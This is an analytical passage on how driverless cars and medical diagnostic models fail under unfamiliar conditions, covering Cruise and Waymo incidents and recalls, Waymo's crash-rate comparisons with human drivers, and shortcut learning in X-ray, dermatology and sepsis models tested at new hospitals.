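On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to get the car out of traffic. That would have been reasonable if another car had scraped the door, but it was the wrong response here. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software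 neither classified nor tracked them.

An attentive person might well have hit her too, since the first collision left very little time to react. But Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have been aware of some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The human driver who hit her first did drive away, but we already know that some people flee after a crash.

Cruise estimated that, before it changed the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a million-mile test would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

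### Two cars and one pickup

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) lists the resulting recall among several that Waymo has issued. (A recall of this kind usually means a software update, and the cars need not go back to a workshop.)

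In its February 2024 recall statement, Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. A vehicle usually goes the way it points, but a towed pickup goes wherever the tow truck goes. A driver who noticed the tow truck would understand this without having seen a pickup at that angle before. Some drivers might still have clipped the pickup, since it was sticking out into a second lane.

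The second collision is the more revealing one. Suppose that one attentive driver in 100 would have hit the pickup (an invented figure). The chance that two unrelated drivers would both hit it is then

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Two cars running the same software are not like two unrelated drivers. If they meet the pickup in nearly the same position, the second will probably make the same mistake as the first. One strange situation can therefore cause a string of crashes until somebody intervenes, and the crashes together are evidence of only one fault.

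### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, during what Insurance Journal described as extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water was too deep to cross.

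The car had detected the danger, but its response was too weak. Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also risky, since another car may hit the stopped car from behind. The software may have given that risk too much weight and slowed the car instead of stopping it. But Waymo does not give a cause, and the software may instead have underestimated the depth of the water.

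Of the failures in this section, driving into floodwater is the one people are most likely to share. The US National Weather Service has long run a campaign called "Turn Around Don't Drown" because drivers so often enter floodwater they can see. A careful driver would have stopped, but anyone who knows how people behave in floods could have predicted this mistake, so it counts against the idea that machine errors never follow human patterns.

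On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. A permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed its report in May. The interim measure reduces the danger but does not improve the cars' ability to judge water.

### Freeway construction zones

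The failures at freeway construction zones continued for much longer. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. The cars "did not recognize" the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

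On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, described a ride at about 70 mph. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Slade as saying the car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* counts 13 entries in all, with no collisions or injuries. All 13 happened on three dates. As with the pickup, cars with the same software were probably repeating the same few mistakes, so 13 entries are much weaker evidence than 13 separate faults would be.

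Cones and closure signs are designed for human drivers, and an attentive person would normally obey them. People do sometimes drive into roadworks by mistake, particularly at a confusing merge. It is hard to say how unusual the cars' behaviour was without knowing how many human drivers made the same mistake on those nights, but a confusing layout alone can't easily explain why seven cars from one company made it in a single day.

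Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May entries. The software had wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A simplified planner shows why it matters which of these it was. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 2 to staying beside merging traffic and a penalty of *W* to driving in a closed lane. Let *P* be the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. The car then enters the lane whenever

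*P* × *W* < 2

If *W* is 10, the car enters the lane only when the software puts the probability of a closure below 20 percent, so entering with cones in plain view would be a failure of recognition. If *W* is 1.5, the car enters even when the software puts that probability at 100 percent, which is a failure of priority. A passenger could not tell the two failures apart, but better recognition of cones would correct only the first. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software is certainly more complicated, but any system that trades risks against each other can fail in both ways.

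The June update addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected a possible zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. According to Waymo's amended recall report of 2 July, the company began the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Its first report was dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026), and the trade press still described the remedy as under development later that month.

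### The same mistake in the autumn

Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones, according to the extracts in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

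We can't tell whether the rate of entries fell after the June update, because we don't know how many closures the cars passed in each period. The raw counts are similar, with 13 entries within 38 days in spring and 11 within 40 days in autumn, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and had more cars in the autumn. The autumn entries show that the update did not eliminate the problem, and that recognising and ranking construction zones was harder to correct than Waymo's return to freeways in June implied.

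In another incident, police were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to slow all the lanes at once. A Waymo car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. Most drivers would understand that the officers meant to hold everybody back, even if they had never seen a traffic break before. The Waymo car may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, but the reports don't describe how its software classified them.

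California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited the traffic break and the three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) states that the restriction applies to driverless testing as well as to the taxi service. The restriction therefore overrides the freeway permission in Waymo's published list of operating conditions. The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

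The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

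Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV let the city service continue instead of revoking Waymo's licence. It treated the cars' good record on ordinary roads as little evidence of how they would handle construction zones.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary one.

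Press reports give conflicting figures for how many vehicles these recalls cover, partly because they mix up the recalls. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The June figure is probably higher because it includes vehicles produced up to 19 May, a month past the flood recall's cutoff. The November recall over closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles of both generations, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* traces a figure of 3,871 for November to a single press report, which had probably repeated the June number. All of these figures count vehicles that could make the mistake because they ran the software, though only a few did make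 it.

### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

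The car had evidently detected the officer and interpreted at least one signal correctly. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car moved off once the officer was out of view. A driver who has just been told to wait knows that the instruction still holds when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Drivers might misread a hand signal or grow impatient, but few who were paying attention would assume that an officer briefly hidden from view had left.

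If that reading is right, the fault resembles the one in Tempe. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her, and Waymo's seems to have dropped an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall also involved cars that stopped correctly and then set off too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

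### Seeing, predicting and choosing

The table sorts the failures by the step that most likely went wrong. It leaves the cause open where the published accounts do not establish one.

| Case | What the car had detected | Step that failed | Would an attentive person have erred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | The pedestrian, under changing labels | Perception and prediction, then the priority given to avoiding false alarms | Probably not |
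| Cruise, San Francisco | An impact, and legs on one camera | Perception (wrong type of collision) | Might have hit her, but would not have driven on |
| Waymo, towed pickup | The pickup | Prediction | Perhaps, but two in a row is unlikely |
| Waymo, flooded road | Possibly impassable water | Probably priority | Quite possibly |
| Waymo, closed ramps in Phoenix | Not the meaning of the signs | Perception | Probably not |
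| Waymo, Bay Area lanes in May | Other hazards, and perhaps the closure | Priority, perception or both | Unlikely in such numbers |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn | Unclear | Perception, and perhaps priority | Unlikely in such numbers |
| Waymo, officer's hand signals | The officer and the first directions | Probably prediction, if the car assumed the instruction had ended | Probably not |

In Tempe, at the towed pickup, on the flooded road and at the officer's intersection, the cars had already detected what they needed to respond to. The Cruise camera had also recorded the woman's legs, but the software did nothing useful with the images. Sharper cameras would have made little difference in these cases. In the Tesla failures that NHTSA is investigating, by contrast, glare, fog or dust may block the cameras' view of the road.

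Most of the distribution-shift research covered earlier measures whether a model can still name an object after the picture changes. A car could do very well on such a test and still fail in most of these ways. To find the Tempe fault in advance, a tester would have had to show the software an object that it kept relabelling and check whether it could still predict the object's path. To find the flood fault, the tester would have had to combine water deep enough to require a stop with a road fast enough to make stopping risky. A tester who checked each ability separately could miss either fault.

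Few of these situations are new to people, either. A driver may go weeks without meeting roadworks or a police officer directing traffic, but most adults have seen both many times, often as passengers. These cases, with the flood as the main exception, are good evidence for the third premise, that machine errors need not follow human patterns. Such errors can still be understandable. Once the NTSB had explained the Tempe crash, an engineer could predict that the same software would have trouble with anyone who was hard to classify, such as a person pushing a loaded shopping trolley. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

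Waymo has had less success with construction zones. By June the company had identified two likely causes of its cars driving into closed lanes and had changed the software to address both, but the cars were doing it again in October.

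## What a long driving record shows about new conditions

Waymo's cars drove a very long way between these failures. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's safety data page. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (about 3, where the human rate implies 58) and 82 percent fewer involving any injury.

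This record supports the strongest reply to the argument about licences. If we trust a new driver because earlier drivers did well, we should similarly trust a machine with a long record of its own, however strange its errors look. Waymo makes a version of this reply, pointing out that its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. It argues that the cars' crash rates would not be so low if they could not handle many of the situations people handle. The inference is fair for situations that often cause crashes, but whether it extends to rare or new ones depends on what the cars encountered in the miles they drove.

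### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark estimates how often local drivers would have crashed if they had driven Waymo's miles. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and excludes freeways. Because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, it counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100.

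It also adjusts for where its cars drive, since people crash more often in dense areas:

benchmark = Σ *w*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate in area *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20 percent of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70 percent of its miles downtown, applying the same importance weighting to areas gives a human rate of 4.8, which is the right comparison for Waymo.

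Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. But Waymo does not apply that correction to crashes in which an airbag went off, and it had 82 percent fewer of those too. The airbag figures also help answer the objection that many driverless cars have nobody inside to injure, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

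*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo researchers of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

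Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over a region that includes Oakland and other nearby areas, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the places its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than people by Waymo's benchmark and 76 percent fewer by the other, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

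### What the miles leave out

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeways where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited and plans to report freeways separately when it has enough. It does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include any freeway driving. Waymo calculates its estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes by multiplying the difference between the two crash rates by all 271.3 million miles, so any freeway miles are counted as street miles. That would make Waymo look slightly better, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile.

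None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither side of the comparison includes much driving in snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. People crash more often per mile late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

The record also pools every version of the software, though this matters less because the fleet has grown so fast that recent versions account for much of the mileage. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles. By June 2026, the rate was 0.67 over 271.3 million miles. That implies a rate of roughly 0.6 for the miles added in between, so the newer software seems to have done at least as well as the older versions. Pooling could still hide a version that got worse at handling uncommon situations.

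### New cities as a test of transfer

If Waymo's software had learned only the streets of its first cities, its crash rate should have risen in new ones. Austin and Atlanta are the newest cities in the data. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes through June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
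|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The percentage reductions are a poor guide to transfer. Waymo's cars crashed about as often in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, but the reduction looks much larger in Atlanta because the human benchmark there is much higher. Waymo's own crash rates are more useful. Its cars had about 18 injury crashes in 29.7 million miles in Austin and Atlanta combined, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.68 in the three older cities. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7, though even 1.7 would be far below the human benchmark.

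Waymo (2026) concluded from its results through March that its safety performance had held up even though its operating environment had "changed substantially" as it added Atlanta and airport service. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in the same announcement that consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. This consistency is good evidence that the cars had not merely memorised a few cities.

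Waymo's record is weaker evidence about conditions nobody prepared for, since the company first validates its system in each new area and decides when it is ready. Its cars can also ask remote staff for information in uncommon situations. The results therefore show that the combination of software, staff and preparation carries over to another American city with little snow. That combination is what matters to someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo in Atlanta, but the company has no time to prepare for a flash flood or a police traffic break.

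Self-driving cars log the fewest miles in a city during their first months there, when conditions are least familiar, and by the time their record is long enough to be informative, the city is no longer new to them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin in 2024 was 3 percent above the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles there, so the true rate could have been several times higher or lower.

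### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known evidence that automated cars do worse in particular conditions comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, controlling for the day of the week and the time of day. The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars (95 percent interval 2.55 to 10.79). The odds were 1.99 times as high for crashes while turning and 0.34 times as high for crashes in rain.

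It is easy to read the first figure as meaning that automated cars crash five times as often at dawn. But the study compares crashes with other crashes, without mileage, so it can't show how often either group crashes. Suppose that over the same distance people have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dawn or dusk, and automated cars have 20, of which 4 are at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio is

(4/16) / (5/95) = 4.75

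although the automated cars had fewer crashes at dawn and dusk as well. A high odds ratio can mean that dawn is where the machine's advantage is smallest.

The study is also dated. Its California crash reports come from several companies and end in mid-2023, and its wider dataset includes crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. Later evidence about turns points the other way. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by type. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. The language model's sorting was imperfect, but it would have had to miss more than half of these crashes to explain the whole difference. Jang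 cautions that the two studies address different questions and are not directly comparable. Waymo's figures, which do include mileage, show 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the human benchmark implies 404.

There is less to go on for dawn and dusk, because Teoh and colleagues count both as daylight. They do report that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of people's. They had no mileage by lighting, so they could not calculate a crash rate for driving in the dark. Their counts still allow a rough check. For every mile driven at any hour, Waymo had about 0.48 times as many crashes in the dark as people did, so

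(Waymo's rate in the dark) / (people's rate in the dark) ≈ 0.48 × (people's share of miles in the dark) / (Waymo's share of miles in the dark)

Waymo would do worse than human drivers in the dark only if the share of its miles driven in the dark were less than about half the human share. That seems unlikely for a taxi service that runs at all hours. The same check is much less informative for wet roads, because Waymo had only two crashes on them.

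### How much an average rules out

A low overall crash rate does limit how bad a machine can be in conditions it meets often. Let *R* be the crash rate over all miles, and suppose that some condition makes up a share *s* of those miles. Even if every crash had happened in that condition, the crash rate there would be only

*R* / *s*

For Waymo, *R* is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a condition makes up half of its miles, the rate in that condition can be at most about 1.3, well below the human average of 3.77. For a condition that makes up 18 percent of the miles, the limit is about equal to the human average. For one that makes up 1 percent, it is 67, or 18 times the human average, and for a condition that never came up there is no limit. These are worst cases, and the cars may be very good in most rare conditions, but we can't tell that from the average alone.

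Even if the comparison covered freeways, it would not count the cars' entries into closed lanes, because nobody was injured. The first of these entries happened in the half-year when Waymo added 100 million miles at a slightly lower injury-crash rate than before. The cars repeatedly made the same odd mistake without becoming more dangerous on average.

The crash rate is the better guide for a passenger on an ordinary street in Phoenix. The cars' entries into closed lanes are a better guide to the next construction zone, because they happened in the same sort of place. Neither is direct evidence about a condition unlike any the cars have met. For such a condition, the best available guide is how the cars performed each time their conditions changed, which has happened only a few times. The moves to new cities went well, judging by crash rates. The move onto freeways went badly at construction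 zones, though the cars' freeway crash rate might still turn out to be lower than human drivers'.

Counted this way, 271 million miles amount to a few trials with mixed results, and a winter in a snowy city would add one more trial.

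## Diagnostic systems at new hospitals

Researchers can test a diagnostic model at another hospital whenever they can get that hospital's stored scans. This is called external validation if the hospital supplied none of the model's training data. Driverless cars have moved to new conditions only a few times, so medicine has far more tests under new conditions than driving does, though many of the best-known ones used models that are now old.

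### What changes between hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, in how technicians use them, in their patients, in how common each disease is, and in how staff record diagnoses. Castro and colleagues sort these differences into five types, partly by distinguishing a patient's anatomy from the image of it.

| What differs | Name in medical imaging | General name | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
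| Patients' age, sex, habits or genetics | Population shift | Covariate shift | Often none needed, if the training data covered such patients |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | Label shift | Reweighting, if the new rate is known |
| Scanner, resolution or protocol | Acquisition shift | Domain shift | Standardising the images, which helps in part |
| How the disease shows in the body | Manifestation shift | Conditional shift | None without strong assumptions |
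| Who labels the images, and by what rules | Annotation shift | Concept shift | Relabelling |

Record-keeping can cause more than one of these types of shift. If two hospitals use different rules for writing "pneumonia" in a report, and researchers treat the reports as the correct answers, the difference is an annotation shift. If the records are the model's input, new codes are more like a new scanner, because they change what the model receives. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls concept shift the hardest type.

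Most of the studies below measure accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A diagnostic model typically gives each patient a score, and AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it:

AUC = P(sick patient scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the hospital acts on a score. It also stays the same if the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes. Both properties make AUC convenient for comparing hospitals. But staff use a particular threshold on their own patients, so the model's performance on the ward can change a lot even when AUC falls only slightly.

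### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from one or two of these sources and tested them on new patients from all three.

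| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The first two models' drops in performance in Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The other three drops were statistically significant.

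The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 when the test mixed the two groups of patients, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the models trained at each place. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays, so a model could do well on the mixture by identifying where an X-ray came from.

We can check how well that would work. In the mixed test, roughly 92 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient would have an AUC of

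0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861, which is higher than either single-hospital model managed on its own patients.

They then showed that a network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, with more than 99.9 percent accuracy on images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. Heat maps of what influenced the network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

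Zech and colleagues then tested whether this shortcut caused the poor transfer. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. The shortcut raised the model's ordinary test score, its AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals, but lowered its AUC in Indiana. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the ordinary test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641.

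The difference in pneumonia rates would matter a great deal to a doctor even if the model used no shortcut. When the researchers set the Mount Sinai model's threshold to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases, 48 percent of the X-rays it flagged at Mount Sinai were real cases, compared with 1.4 percent at NIH. If the model had been just as accurate at NIH, the figure there would have been only about 2 percent, because the disease was so much rarer. A radiologist who applied the same standard of evidence at both hospitals would face the same problem.

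The rates are not quite comparable. Most of Mount Sinai's images were of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The move between hospitals therefore combined at least a prevalence shift and an annotation shift.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 several teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, taking the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. A model could then get every diagnosis right by telling the collections apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what they had learned.

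In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports on a model trained on positive images from publications and websites and negative images from NIH. Its AUC was 0.992 on new images from those collections and 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A model trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on images from the first model's collections.

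DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find the shortcuts. They first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays to pass for positive ones. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the letters and the edges.

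The third method was to edit the images by hand. When the researchers put the side marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one, the model's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. This result came from a single pair of images, but repeating the test on a random sample confirmed that the models used the markers.

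Cropping out the markers and retraining did not improve accuracy at other hospitals, probably because the images contained many other clues to their source. Better data did help. DeGrave reports that a model trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period had an AUC of 0.80 on the outside collection. The model trained on the original Spanish data had an AUC of 0.70, although it had about twenty times as many images.

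External validation would not have caught all of this. Men were more likely to be positive in both datasets, and the models could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray. A model that relied on sex would keep that part of its accuracy at the second set of hospitals but could lose it at a third. A good external score is therefore much better evidence than an internal one, but it still measures accuracy only at the hospitals tested.

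A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as one major reason.

### Ink on the skin

Some clinics mark a suspicious mole with a purple surgical pen before photographing or removing it. Winkler, Fink, Toberer and colleagues (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how the ink affected a network already certified as a medical device in Europe. They compared its output for 130 lesions (107 benign, 23 melanomas) with and without the markings.

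The network correctly cleared 84.1 percent of the benign moles when the skin had no ink on it, but only 45.8 percent when it was marked with blue ink. It caught nearly all the melanomas either way. Heat maps linked the extra false alarms to the ink, and the false alarms went away when the researchers cropped it out of the pictures. This probably happened because doctors mark the moles that worry them, so ink and melanoma often appeared together in the training photos.

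This change is an acquisition shift, and it can happen without a new hospital. A clinic could cause it by photographing moles after marking them instead of before. A dermatologist might also take a colleague's mark as a hint that a mole is suspicious, but would know that the ink is not part of the mole.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model came with a widely used American electronic health record system and calculated its scores from those records, so it could not rely on shortcuts in images. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent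 of the patients who developed sepsis.

The move to Michigan may not explain the whole gap, because the developer and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Some of the gap may be due to annotation shift, meaning that the outcome the researchers measured was partly different from the one the model was trained to predict.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the medical news site STAT, the company changed the definition of sepsis onset and advised hospitals to tune the model to their own patients before using it. Tuning is a sensible response to differences between hospitals, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so one hospital's results become weaker evidence of how the model will perform at the next.

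### How large are the losses now?

More recent results show smaller drops in performance. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model both where it was developed and elsewhere. Only six studies, all of CT or MRI scans, met their criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03.

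They also warn in their summary that specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24 percentage points. That figure comes from one study of a model that detects broken necks. Its specificity was 94 percent in its original setting and 70 percent in a sample of older trauma patients, 50 with fractures and 50 without. In two of the other studies specificity rose, and in another it fell by one point. So the typical loss was small, but six studies are too few to tell how common large losses are. An earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which Suleman and colleagues also cite, is more informative about this. In that review, 81 percent of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

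One breast-imaging study found larger losses. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took three models trained at Duke University and tested them on 103 mammogram images from 58 patients at Emory University. The AUC for telling malignant masses from benign ones fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for the first model, 0.88 to 0.69 for the second and 0.88 to 0.80 for the third, an average fall of 0.12. With so few patients, the confidence intervals overlap, so the fall for any one model could be due to chance. The AUC fell for all three models, but they were tested on the same patients, so this is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

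The third model, a standard image-recognition network, lost the least by this measure. But Moffett and colleagues report that, at a fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged 7 of 42 benign images (17 percent) at Duke and 43 of 76 (57 percent) at Emory. It also caught a larger share of the cancers at Emory (26 of 27 images, compared with 29 of 36), which suggests that its scores were higher there for patients with and without cancer. Emory could correct much of that by raising the threshold, but only after checking the model against its own biopsies.

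The first model, IAIA-BL, tested whether avoiding shortcuts is enough. Its developers had used a radiologist's outlines of 15 masses to train it to rely on the mass and ignore the surrounding tissue. It still did so at Emory, where nearly all of the image area that most influenced its output lay inside the region marked by radiologists. Yet its accuracy fell by about as much as the standard network's, which shows that a model can rely on the right part of an image and still misclassify the mass.

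Moffett and colleagues thought all five types of shift were relevant. Duke's test images came mostly from General Electric machines, and Emory's all came from Hologic machines. Emory's patients were younger. Cancer appeared in 26 percent of Emory's images and 46 percent of Duke's. One radiologist had labelled the Duke images, and several had labelled Emory's. The models' training images probably didn't include some of the forms that masses took at Emory. Because these differences occurred together, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

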